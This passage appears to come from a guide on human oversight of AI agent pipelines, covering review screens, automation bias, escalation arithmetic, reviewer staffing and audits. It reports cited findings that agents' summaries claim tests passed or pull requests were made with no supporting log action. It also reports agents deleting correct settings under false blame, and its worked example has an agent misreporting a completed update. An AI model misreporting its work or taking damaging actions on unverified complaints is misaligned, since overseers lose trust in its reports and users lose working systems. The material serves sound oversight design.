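In the third study, a new interface linked the requirements and assumptions to the matching steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. When they recognised a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary trace. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary trace, but the study was too small for that difference to be meaningful. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers in each condition. When they missed one, their average confidence was 4.8 out of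 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the ordinary trace.

The tick marks may explain the extra confidence. The interface put a green tick beside any requirement that the agent's trace described as met, even if the trace was wrong. A safer first screen would state the decision the operator has to make and list the requirements and assumptions, each linked to its original source. It would show a tick only beside items that ordinary software had confirmed. Nobody has tested that version, but it would keep the most useful part of the design without presenting the agent's output as verification.

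### What agents' reports leave out

When an agent finishes, it usually writes a short report, which is often all the operator reads. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such reports with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. The software around the agent records the log, so the agent can't rewrite it. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report contained four claims. On average, reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and a model that read only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log.

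A short report has to leave most actions out, but unsupported claims are a more serious problem. About a third of the claims were about outcomes, such as all tests passing, and some of these had no supporting action. In one session where the agent claimed that all tests passed, it had searched the test files but never run a test. In another, the agent reported creating a pull request, but the log contained no command that would have created one. The study can't show how common such claims are, because the model used to match claims to actions often gave different results from a human check.

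When the agent departed from its original plan, reports also tended to describe something closer to the plan than what it had done, so an operator who compares only the plan and the report may miss the departure. Omissions were little help in identifying the sessions whose code a developer later changed, because reports from those sessions left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than other reports did.

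Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend showing the report, the plan and the log together. Since people struggle with long logs, software should find the log entry that supports each claim and flag any claim that has none.

### Whether to judge before seeing the models' answers

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people must think before accepting a suggestion. A common method is to hide the model's answer until the person has committed to their own. According to the summary of earlier experiments in *AI Watchdog* (2026), it reduces automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations do. But three versions of cognitive forcing failed among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

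Advice still influences people who commit to an answer first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate, saw an AI system's figure and then revised their own. On average they moved about halfway towards the AI's figure, and it influenced them whether it was better or worse than their first estimate. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports similar gains in accuracy for physicians who judged first and those who worked alongside the AI from the start. Those who judged first ended up agreeing with the AI more, though there were only five of them.

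People can also hold on to a wrong first answer. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 human judgments from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. People whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's correct answer only 34% of the time. People who were right kept their answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong.

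The researchers propose an alternative in which nobody sees the AI's answer before judging. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides. In simulations that combined the recorded judgments, this method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

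That result may not hold for escalated cases. The method did about 10 points better than advice when the AI was right and about 12 points worse when it was wrong. If those effects held, the method would beat advice only when the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. The AI was right in 77% of the cases tested, but a pipeline escalates the cases its models are most likely to get wrong. A firm should measure how often its models are right on escalated cases before adopting the method.

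For a short question that the operator can answer from documents, such as one about a date or an account number, forming a judgment before seeing the models' answers is probably worth the small effort. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a suitable procedure in which the professional records an answer, the main evidence and a confidence level before the screen shows the models' answers. The proposal leaves open whether this prevents harmful reliance or entrenches a wrong first answer. Either way, the firm gets a record of when the models changed the operator's mind.

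The evidence for forcing questions is weaker for longer work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to predict what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no questions. The assumptions group accepted the fewest flawed drafts, but the difference was statistically significant only against the group that predicted changes. After the researchers adjusted for the tasks and for participants' traits, the assumptions group was less likely to give accurate feedback than the group with no questions. These inconsistent results give a firm little reason to add such questions to every review.

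### How to show a disagreement

After the operator has committed to an answer, the screen has to show the models' conclusions. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied how panels of AI advisers affected 348 people who predicted incomes, reoffending or dating choices. Participants answered first, saw advice from one, three or five advisers, and then gave a final answer. Three advisers led to better answers than one on two of the three tasks, but five were not significantly better than one on any task.

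Participants found it hard to resist a unanimous panel. On the income task, those whose first answer was right kept it 21% of the time when all three advisers wrongly disagreed with them, and 60% of the time when one adviser dissented from the wrong majority. But a dissenting adviser also made participants whose first answer was wrong less likely to switch to a correct majority (46% of the time, compared with 90% when the panel was unanimous). When five advisers split three to two, the advice didn't significantly improve accuracy on any task.

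The advisers were simple statistical models that were right 70% of the time, so the exact figures won't apply to a business pipeline. But the results are a good reason not to reduce a disagreement between models to a line such as "two of three models recommend payment". The screen should show every distinct answer in an order that doesn't favour the majority.

A close vote gives the operator little information, so the screen should also explain why the answers differ. If two models used different documents or interpreted the same instruction differently, the operator needs to resolve that difference. Software can often find it by comparing the sources and assumptions each model recorded when it gave its first, independent answer.

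### What evidence to attach

Original evidence seems to help people more than a model's opinion of it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had people and an AI fact-checker judge 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%, so sending those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

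Giving the human reviewers search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. This implies that the reviewers were right on about 85% of the hard sentences. They relied too much on the AI when the display included its explanation, verdict and confidence.

As reviewers gained practice, even the plain evidence stopped helping, and the displays that pushed them towards an answer became harmful. A firm should therefore retest its display after reviewers have used it for a while.

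The evidence also has to be quick to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem. A link to the relevant clause of a contract meets that condition, while a link to the whole contract may not.

### Whether to add an AI critique

A critique points to a possible error, which could help a reviewer who doesn't know what to check. *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, an early OpenAI paper, reports that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's critiques. OpenAI then trained CriticGPT to find bugs in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), people who used CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than people working alone and reported fewer invented problems than the model did alone. But Jain and colleagues point out that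 the combination did not outperform the model.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the code reviewer that OpenAI put into service instead of CriticGPT, which its successors' developers considered unsuitable for everyday use. The new reviewer can read the whole project and run code, whereas many earlier reviewers were given little more than the proposed change. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. Developers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments, which suggests that many were useful, though a developer can also act on a mistaken comment.

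The developers chose to miss some real problems in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a noisy reviewer. Their rule is to show a finding only if its expected benefit exceeds the cost of checking it and the expected cost of a false alarm. Suppose a correct finding saves €200, checking it costs €10, and a false alarm costs another €20 in disruption. If P is the chance that the finding is correct, it is worth showing when

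200P − 10 − 20(1 − P) > 0

This is true when P is above about 14%.

The reviewer withholds some doubtful findings, so code that receives no comments may still have faults. Trębacz and colleagues warn teams not to treat an absence of comments as a guarantee. An operator's screen should show a critique only after the operator has made an initial judgment, and should present it as a question to investigate, with a link to the evidence.

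### When the correction is wrong

When an operator disagrees with the models, the operator may be wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. They first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, then consulted the experts who had supplied the problems and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in every such case, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

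The experts found their errors because someone checked the disagreement before finalizing the score. Similarly, before overruling a model, an operator should check that the firm's own reference record, such as a supplier register or an answer key, is current and applies to the case. This check matters more as models improve, because mistakes in the record will cause a larger share of disagreements.

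A wrong correction can do further damage when an agent acts on it. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when someone falsely blames their correct work for a later problem. They built 365 tasks in which the agent had evidence supporting its work but couldn't access the facts that would settle the complaint. The complaint didn't say what to change, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

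All 14 models damaged correct work in some runs, from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. In one task, an infrastructure leader blamed a website's security certificate setting for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol identified that no replacement certificate was available but deleted the setting anyway, which cut off secure access to the site. Three other models kept the setting and requested a check from the provider. Complaints framed with authority did more harm than any other kind of pressure tested, which is a concern when the complaint comes from the operator.

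The researchers tested several protections with two of the models. Without them, the models damaged correct work in 41.9% of runs. Requiring new, checkable evidence before the agent reversed verified work cut this to 13.2%. Blocking irreversible actions when the agent seemed to be accepting blame without evidence cut it to 10.8%. Every complaint in the test was false, so the results don't show how often these protections would block a needed correction.

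An operator can reduce both risks by sending the evidence with the correction. If the operator writes only "The date is wrong, please fix it," the agent has to guess what to change. A useful correction includes the field, the old and new values, the source, and what the agent must leave alone. It also includes an instruction to stop and report any contrary evidence before making the change.

### A contract date, from screen to verified correction

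Suppose the building firm signs a scaffolding contract on 2 March 2026. The hire ends 26 weeks after it starts, but it renews for another 13 weeks, at €600 a week, unless the firm gives four weeks' notice. One model enters an end date of 31 August and a notice deadline of 3 August in the contract register. A second model checks the entry and gives an end date of 14 September and a deadline of 17 August, so the pipeline escalates the case.

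The first screen shows the question of when the scaffolding hire ends and why the date matters. If the recorded date is too late, the firm could miss the deadline and owe €7,800. If it is too early, the supplier could remove the scaffolding before the work is finished. The screen links to the contract and the project file but hides the models' answers. The operator counts 26 weeks from the signature date on the front page and enters 31 August with moderate confidence.

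The screen then shows where the models differ.

| | 31 August | 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| Start date used | 2 March | 16 March |
| Assumption | The hire starts on signature | The hire starts when the supplier hands over the scaffolding |
| Source | Front page of the contract | Clause 4 and the handover certificate |

The operator and the first model agree, so a vote would keep the wrong date. The operator opens clause 4, which starts the hire on the date shown on the handover certificate, 16 March. An amendment missing from the file could have changed the terms, and neither model could detect it, so the operator asks the supplier. The supplier confirms that there is no amendment and that the hire ends on 14 September.

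The operator records the ruling in a form that both the agent and a later reviewer can use.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | When does the hire start and end? |
| Ruling | It starts on 16 March and ends on 14 September 2026 |
| Evidence | Clause 4, the handover certificate and the supplier's written confirmation |
| Changes | End date from 31 August to 14 September, and notice deadline from 3 August to 17 August, wherever they appear for this contract |
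| Leave alone | Price, supplier details and all other contracts |
| First answer | 31 August, changed after reading clause 4 |

The agent receives this record and reports that it has updated both dates everywhere. Software then compares the register before and after the update and confirms that only the two named fields changed. It also searches the firm's other systems for the old dates and finds a calendar reminder still set for 3 August. The log contains no calendar action, so the agent's report was wrong.

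The operator sends the reminder back with the same evidence. After the second attempt, the operator opens the calendar and sees the reminder on 17 August. The operator then repeats the search and finds no other old dates for this contract, so the correction is complete.

The first model may have made the same mistake elsewhere, so the operator searches for other contracts in which the hire starts at handover. Three have end dates counted from signature. The operator checks each handover certificate before changing anything, because an amendment to the contract could make the recorded end date correct.

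## Working out how much review is needed

Checking a case as thoroughly as the contract date was checked takes time, so a firm has to decide how many cases to treat that way. That number depends on how many errors the firm can tolerate in the finished work and how well its reviewers perform. From these, the firm can work out how many hours of review it needs, and then how many reviewers.

### Adding up the errors that remain

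Suppose a pipeline makes E errors before any review. Escalation sends V cases to the operator, with an exposure rate of x. The operator has a catch rate of c and a false correction rate of f. The finished work then contains:

- errors the operator never sees: E(1 − x)
- errors the operator sees but misses: Ex(1 − c)
- correct outputs the operator spoils: (V − Ex)f

The number of remaining errors is the sum of these:

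E(1 − x) + Ex(1 − c) + (V − Ex)f

For example, suppose 40 of 1,000 invoices are wrong, and the pipeline escalates 150 invoices, including 30 of the wrong ones. The operator catches 60% of the errors in the escalated invoices and introduces errors into 2% of the correct ones. The operator never sees 10 errors, misses 12 and introduces 2.4 on average, so about 24 invoices are wrong at the end.

By the same calculation, raising the catch rate to 80% would remove another six errors. Escalating all 1,000 invoices to the same operator would leave about 35 wrong, because the operator would miss 16 errors and wrongly change 19 of the 960 correct invoices.

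### What the market questions would have needed

The table uses real figures for everything except the reviewer. They come from Kota's 1,189 prediction-market questions, on which a majority vote of three models made 203 errors. Nobody reviewed those answers, so the table uses three hypothetical reviewers. The weak one catches 50% of errors and makes 5% of correct answers wrong, while the strong one catches 90% and makes 2% wrong. Even the weak reviewer's 50% may be too high for some kinds of work, since developers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues caught 39% of silent defects.

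| Answers sent to the reviewer | Reviews | Errors never shown | Accuracy, perfect reviewer | Accuracy, weak reviewer | Accuracy, strong reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 203 | 82.9% | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| Split votes | 211 | 114 | 90.4% | 86.2% | 89.5% |
| Split votes and the least confident unanimous ones | 298 | 88 | 92.6% | 87.0% | 91.3% |
| All except confident unanimous votes | 626 | 12 | 99.0% | 89.1% | 96.7% |
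| All | 1,189 | 0 | 100% | 87.3% | 96.6% |

With split votes and a weak reviewer, 114 errors never reach the reviewer. The reviewer misses half of the other 89 and changes about six of the 122 correct answers to wrong ones, which leaves about 165 errors.

If the pipeline escalates only split votes, even a perfect reviewer can't raise accuracy above 90.4%. Escalating everything except confident unanimous votes raises that limit to 99.0%, but the weak reviewer reaches only 89.1%. The strong reviewer slightly exceeds 89.1% by reviewing split votes alone, with a third as many reviews. A firm with a weak reviewer should therefore try to improve the reviewing before paying for much more of it.

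Reviewing every answer makes the weak reviewer's results worse. The 563 confident unanimous answers contain only 12 errors. The weak reviewer would catch six of them but make about 28 correct answers wrong. The strong reviewer would catch about 11 errors and introduce about 11, so more than 500 extra reviews would leave the number of errors roughly the same.

At four minutes per review, the split votes take 14 hours and the 626 cases take 42. In the extra 28 hours, the strong reviewer removes about 86 errors, or one every 19 minutes, and the weak reviewer removes about 35, or one every 47 minutes. Whether the extra review is worthwhile depends on the cost of an error, as in the per-case cost rule for escalation.

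These figures assume that a reviewer performs equally well on every kind of case, which is unlikely. The 415 cases that the broader rule adds to the split votes are all unanimous, and Tsuchiya and Baba found that people have trouble resisting a unanimous panel. If the strong reviewer caught 90% of the errors in split votes but only 50% of those in unanimous ones, accuracy would be 93.2% instead of 96.7%. Hiding the models' answers until the reviewer has judged the case might prevent some of that loss. A firm should measure the catch rate separately for each reason a case is sent for review.

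### Working back from a target

A firm can also start from the accuracy it needs and calculate how good the reviewer has to be. A target of 95% on the market questions allows 59 errors. A firm that escalates only split votes can't meet that target, because 114 errors never reach the reviewer.

If the pipeline escalates everything except confident unanimous votes, 12 errors never reach the reviewer, who can leave 47 more uncorrected. A reviewer who spoils 2% of correct answers introduces about nine errors. That reviewer can miss at most 38 of the 191 errors they see, so they must catch about 80%. A reviewer who spoils 5% must catch about 87%. If a trial shows that the firm's reviewers catch only 60%, the firm has to prepare cases better, find better models or accept a lower target.

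Even these calculations are somewhat optimistic, because a confidence cutoff set on these questions may work less well on new ones.

### Testing an oversight rule before relying on it

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for dealing with this problem, called Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY). The framework comes mainly from Scale AI, a company that produces data and tests for AI developers. READY evaluates the agent and its human reviewers together, in four steps.

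1. **Define success.** The firm decides what counts as a successful case. A correct answer may not be enough if the work also has to cite its evidence or follow a required procedure.
2. **Search for the cheapest rule that meets the target.** The agent works through a set of representative cases whose right answers are known. Using half of them, called the development cases, the firm compares possible oversight rules and picks the cheapest one that reaches the required reliability.
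3. **Freeze the rule.** The firm fixes the threshold and every other detail before it looks at the results on the other half.
4. **Test the rule on the held-out cases.** The rule qualifies only if its reliability, after an allowance for luck, still meets the target. If it fails, the firm can't adjust the threshold and try again on the same cases. It needs new ones.

When people review only finished work, the review threshold doesn't affect what the agent did, so the firm can run the agent once and try every threshold on the saved results. If each review costs the same, the cheapest rule sends the fewest cases to a person. When people step in during a run, their decisions change what the agent does next, so the firm has to run or simulate the agent again for each rule. Chatrath and colleagues have not yet tested oversight during a run.

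The allowance for luck is valid only if the test cases are independent. Cases about the same patient tend to succeed or fail together, so the procedure treats them as a group. An invoice desk would have to group invoices from the same supplier, since one misread contract can cause errors in all of them.

By default, the procedure counts every failure equally. A firm that could lose far more from some errors than others can add a limit on severe losses, but estimating the rarest losses takes many test cases.

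### What a clinical audit required

The researchers tried the procedure on a clinical audit, which checks past patient records against a medical standard. One question was whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. To answer, the agent has to find the patient's kidney function before the scan, follow the later blood tests, rule out patients already on dialysis and apply the official criteria. The agent answers yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous", and gives a percentage confidence. Answers below a confidence threshold go to a clinician.

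Sixteen systems answered the same 750 questions, half of which were used for development and half held out. In the main analysis, success meant matching the verdict of the reference answer. The target success rate was 76%, and the researchers assumed that the clinician would resolve 90% of escalated cases correctly. The table shows seven of the systems.

| System | Accuracy without review | Sent to review | Estimated reliability with review | After allowance for luck |
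|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 33.9% | 80.9% | 77.7% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 61.9% | 87.4% | 85.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% (fails) |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

(The accuracy without review comes from the development cases, and the other figures from the held-out ones.)

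GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review. Sonnet's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were right. On the half of the development cases where each system was most confident, Sonnet was right 83.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 79.2%. More of Sonnet's answers could therefore go unreviewed without letting as many errors through. A firm that compared only their accuracy would not expect this difference in staffing.

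For example, Sonnet kept 264 of the 375 held-out cases and got 221 of them right. The other 111 went to review, which would get about 100 right at the assumed success rate. That gives 321 correct answers out of 375, or 85.6%.

That is well above the 76% target, partly because the researchers required 81% on the development cases to leave a safety margin. Over a range of targets, 95% of the rules chosen with the margin passed the held-out test, compared with 46% of those chosen without it. GLM-5.2 failed even with the margin. Its estimated reliability met the target, but by too little to rule out luck, and so few cases went to review that even a perfect reviewer could not have made it pass.

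Much of the review is therefore needed to be confident that a system meets the target. GPT-5.5 was within half a percentage point of the target without any review, yet its rule sent 21% of cases to a clinician. The allowance for luck was about three percentage points for most systems. Using four times as many test cases would roughly halve this allowance, so a firm that processes thousands of similar cases a week might avoid a lot of review by labelling a larger test set.

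The share of cases sent to review at a single target can also mislead, so it is fairer to compare systems over several targets. Qwen-3.7-Plus ranked its answers better than MiniMax-M3 and was equally accurate, but it needed almost twice as much review. Systems tend to repeat a few confidence values, so the review threshold can move only in jumps, and the threshold available to Qwen overshot the target by 11 points. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave only five different confidence values and met the requirement only when a clinician decided every case.

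### Why the assumed reviewer limits the result

No clinician reviewed the escalated cases, so the results depend on the assumed 90% success rate. With it, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

(share kept × accuracy on kept cases) + (share reviewed × reviewer's success rate)

Reliability is a weighted average of the two rates, so it can't be higher than the larger one. None of the systems was more than 90% accurate on the cases it kept, at any threshold the researchers observed, so reliability could not exceed 90% under any rule. At a target of 85%, every system already had to send more than 90% of cases to review, because the five-point margin raised the search's actual target to the 90% limit.

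A pipeline can do better than its reviewer if it skips review only on cases where it is more accurate than the reviewer. In Kota's test, the confident unanimous answers were 97.9% right, which raised the total above the strong reviewer's success rate of about 96% on the other 626 cases.

The researchers repeated the search with other assumptions about the clinician. The next table shows the share of cases the two similar systems had to send to review.

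| Assumed reviewer success | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% |
| 85% | 29.6% | 49.9% |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| 95% | 25.6% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% |

The two systems need almost the same amount of review when the reviewer is perfect, but GPT-5.4 needs far more when the reviewer succeeds only 80% of the time. That rate is below the 81% that the search requires, so the cases the system keeps have to make up the difference. If a system's confidence tracks its errors poorly, it must send many cases to review before the remaining ones are accurate enough. Nine of the 16 systems couldn't reach that point and sent everything to review. How well a model's confidence tracks its errors therefore matters less to a firm with excellent reviewers.

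The reviewer's success rate also differs from the catch rate because it includes cases the model already had right. If Sonnet was as accurate on the held-out cases as on the development ones, it was right on about 51 of the 111 it sent to review. To reach 90% on those 111, a clinician who never overturned a correct verdict would have to fix 49 of the 60 wrong ones, a catch rate of about 81%. That is twice the rate in the silent-defect experiment, although clinicians auditing familiar kinds of records might do better than developers reviewing code.

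Sonnet's rule would still have passed with a weaker reviewer. The minimum success rate it needed was 67.7%, which by the same estimate means a catch rate of about 40%. Chatrath and colleagues report this minimum for each rule, and it is perhaps the most useful number for a firm, because a trial can test directly whether real reviewers reach it. The trial should use cases that the rule would escalate, since those are usually harder than average.

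### How many agents one person can supervise

Multiplying the number of reviews by the time each takes gives the hours of work, but not the number of agents or cases one person can keep up with. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich (2003) addressed this problem for robots by proposing a measure called fan-out, the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Fan-out depends on neglect tolerance, which is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction effort, which is roughly the time a person needs to get it working well again.

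fan-out = (interaction effort + neglect tolerance) / interaction effort

If an agent works alone for 12 minutes and then needs four minutes of attention, each cycle lasts 16 minutes and the fan-out is 16/4 = 4. While the operator deals with one agent, the other three are working. A fan-out of 1 means the agent needs constant attention.

A firm can therefore raise fan-out by making agents more independent or by making each interaction shorter, but the two can conflict. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that works alone for a long time but accepts instructions only in formal logic. Writing the instructions could take so long that the operator has less free time than before. Slowing a robot down also raises its neglect tolerance, but with no benefit to anyone.

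Interaction effort is hard to measure because most of it is thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) measured fan-out and how long robots stayed active, then used the equation to calculate the effort.

### What later studies corrected

The formula gives an upper limit. Olsen and Goodrich warned that interaction effort rises as people supervise more robots, because they have to remember what each one is doing. There may also be too little useful work for extra robots, or the robots may get in one another's way.

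The formula also leaves out waiting time. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, describe several ways time is lost. A robot may wait because the operator is busy with other robots or hasn't noticed that it needs help. The operator also spends time deciding which robot to attend to next.

In a simulation of several unmanned vehicles, Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that including waiting times cut the predicted number of vehicles per operator by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of what was happening. The prediction fell by 36% even when the vehicles were highly automated and the operator dealt only with exceptions, which is the arrangement closest to a pipeline that escalates selected cases.

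A rough way to allow for waiting time is to count it as interaction effort. If the operator takes four minutes to notice that an agent has stopped and another four to deal with it, the fan-out in the earlier example drops from 4 to (8 + 12)/8 = 2.5.

False alarms reduce fan-out further. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, point out that the original formula leaves them out and assumes an operator who moves neatly from one robot to the next. A pipeline that escalates mostly correct invoices needs attention much more often than its real errors would require.

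Silent defects can hide the need for supervision. Olsen and Goodrich noted that a robot may move quickly towards its target while heading into a dead end, so its performance looks good when it is making things worse. An agent working from a misread contract also appears to need no attention. If a firm measures neglect tolerance by how long agents run before they stop or ask for help, it will overestimate how many agents one person can supervise.

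### Why waits grow so quickly

Escalated cases arrive unevenly, so a reviewer who has enough hours on average can still fall behind. A simple model of a queue shows by how much. Suppose one reviewer takes four minutes per case on average and can therefore handle 15 an hour. Cases arrive at random, the reviewer takes them in order, and review times vary widely around the average. If u is the share of time the reviewer is busy, then

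average wait = average review time × u / (1 − u)

With 10 cases an hour, the reviewer is busy two-thirds of the time, so the average wait is 4 × (2/3)/(1/3) = 8 minutes.

| Cases per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 8 minutes |
| 12 | 80% | 16 minutes |
| 13 | 87% | 26 minutes |
| 14 | 93% | 56 minutes |
| 15 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

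Raising a reviewer's load from 10 cases an hour to 14 adds 40% to the work but makes the wait seven times as long. At 14 cases an hour, the reviewer is busy 93% of the time and has almost no slack to clear a sudden run of cases. In a pipeline that processes 100 invoices an hour, a designer could cause this by loosening the escalation rule so that 14% of invoices go to the reviewer instead of 10%.

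A firm can also use the formula to work out how many cases a reviewer can take for a given average wait. If the firm accepts an average wait of 15 minutes, one reviewer can take just under 12 cases an hour and should expect to be free about a fifth of the time. Filling that free time with more cases will lengthen the wait.

The model's exact figures depend on its assumptions. If every review took exactly four minutes, the waits would be half as long. The waits would be longer if cases arrived in batches, for example because the pipeline processes the day's post all at once. The 56 minutes is a long-run average, so waits will usually be shorter for a reviewer who starts each day with an empty queue.

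Sharing a queue shortens waits. If two reviewers each received 14 cases an hour in separate queues, the average wait would be 56 minutes. If they took the same 28 cases from one queue, the average would fall to about 27 minutes, because neither would sit idle while the other had a backlog. Bush (2015), in *Shared UAV enterprise operator pooling framework (SUAVE)*, applied this kind of analysis to pools of drone operators. Adding a second reviewer to a single queue of 14 cases an hour would cut the average wait from 56 minutes to about one.

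The same arithmetic gives a staffing level for the market questions, assuming all 1,189 arrive evenly over a 40-hour week. Escalating only split votes would produce about five reviews an hour, which one person could handle with an average wait of about two minutes. Escalating everything except confident unanimous votes would produce almost 16 an hour, which is more than one person could clear, but two people sharing a queue would keep the average wait below two minutes. Adding the second reviewer to allow this broader escalation would raise accuracy from 89.5% to 96.7% if the reviewers are strong, but only from 86.2% to 89.1% if they are weak.

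How much a wait matters depends on the work. An invoice can usually wait 56 minutes, but an agent that has stopped to ask a question does nothing useful in that time. Long queues may also make reviewers hurry, which would lower the catch rate that the whole calculation depends on.

### Developers who run several agents

Studies of software developers give some idea of how many language-model agents people supervise in practice. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at a research organisation who regularly run several coding agents at once. Most ran two to four at a time, most commonly three. The most anyone had run this way was eight, although one person also described giving small, separate jobs to as many as 20 agents in the cloud.

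A fan-out of three would mean that each agent works alone for about twice as long as it needs attention. The interviewees also described the waits that the robot researchers had identified. Agents stopped to ask a question or report an error, and these were the signals people most often missed. One interviewee kept returning to a session to find it stuck. Another had forgotten what they had told an agent by the time they got back to it.

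Eleven of the 14 interviewees divided the work so that agents wouldn't change one another's output. Crandall and Cummings also assumed independent tasks in their analysis. Independence matters because when agents work on overlapping parts of a project, their results have to be reconciled. One developer found that this took longer than doing the jobs one after another would have.

The researchers then built ParallelPilot, a tool that plans which jobs can run side by side, records each agent's work and shows on a dashboard which agents need attention. Sixteen developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, each worked on two small projects, one with the tool and one without. Each project had six requested changes and a 20-minute limit.

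| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents in use at once (average) | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Changes completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Changes completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (self-rated, out of 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control (self-rated, out of 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeded in redirecting agents (self-rated, out of 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

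Developers completed changes 63% faster with the tool and used about one more agent at the same time. They also got better at noticing when agents needed help, which fits Cummings and Mitchell's finding that losing track was the main source of delay. But the small gains in control and in redirecting agents could be due to chance. Nine of the 16 developers said the tool didn't change how easily they could verify the output, and one felt less inclined to inspect the work closely.

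The experiment also left out most of the review. Participants didn't have to check the code or merge the changes into a shared project, and the researchers only lightly checked that the reported changes were present. The figure of 3.25 agents therefore measures how many agents a person can keep busy, and it is weak evidence of how many a person can supervise at a given reliability.

Review can take up much of that capacity. The agent that works alone for 12 minutes and needs four minutes of attention has a fan-out of 4. If its finished work also needs eight minutes of review each time, the operator spends 12 minutes on every cycle and the fan-out falls to 2. A firm whose staff each run four agents should therefore find out how long they spend checking the results before assuming that four is a safe number.

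## Checking the pipeline and its reviewers in use

A review plan depends on the pipeline's error rate and the reviewers' catch rate, which the firm measured before putting the pipeline into use. Both can change during real work, and the firm may not notice, because nobody looks at the cases the pipeline finishes alone and reviewers don't know which errors they missed. The firm therefore has to keep measuring both rates.

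### Auditing the cases on which the models agreed

A rule that escalates disagreements can't expose false agreement, so someone has to look for it:

1. Divide the finished cases into groups, such as those the models disputed, those they agreed to pay and those they agreed to refuse.
2. Draw a random sample from each group.
3. Have someone who knows the work judge each sampled case blind, without seeing the models' answers or knowing which group the case came from.
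4. Multiply the error rate in each group's sample by the size of the group, then add up the results.

Wang (2026), in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, used this method on a system in which a model decides whether a home-care agency should ask each caregiver to take a shift. Wang compared the recorded decisions of the model in use, GPT-5.4-nano, with those of a smaller model trained to copy it. The two disagreed on 77 of 880 cases. A professional scheduler judged all 77 blind, along with 115 of the 803 cases on which the models agreed. The error counts for the agreed cases can be calculated from the published rates.

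| Group | Cases | Judged | Errors by the model in use, among those judged | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models disagreed | 77 | 77 | 48 | 48 |
| Both approved the caregiver | 568 | 66 | 7 | 60 |
| Both rejected the caregiver | 235 | 49 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 880 | 192 | 57 | 118 |

Only 41% of the estimated errors were in disputed cases. A firm that checked only those cases would have found 48 errors and put the error rate at about 5%, when it was about 13%. Without weighting, the 192 judged cases would have given an error rate of 30%, which is too high because the scheduler judged every disputed case but only one in seven of the others.

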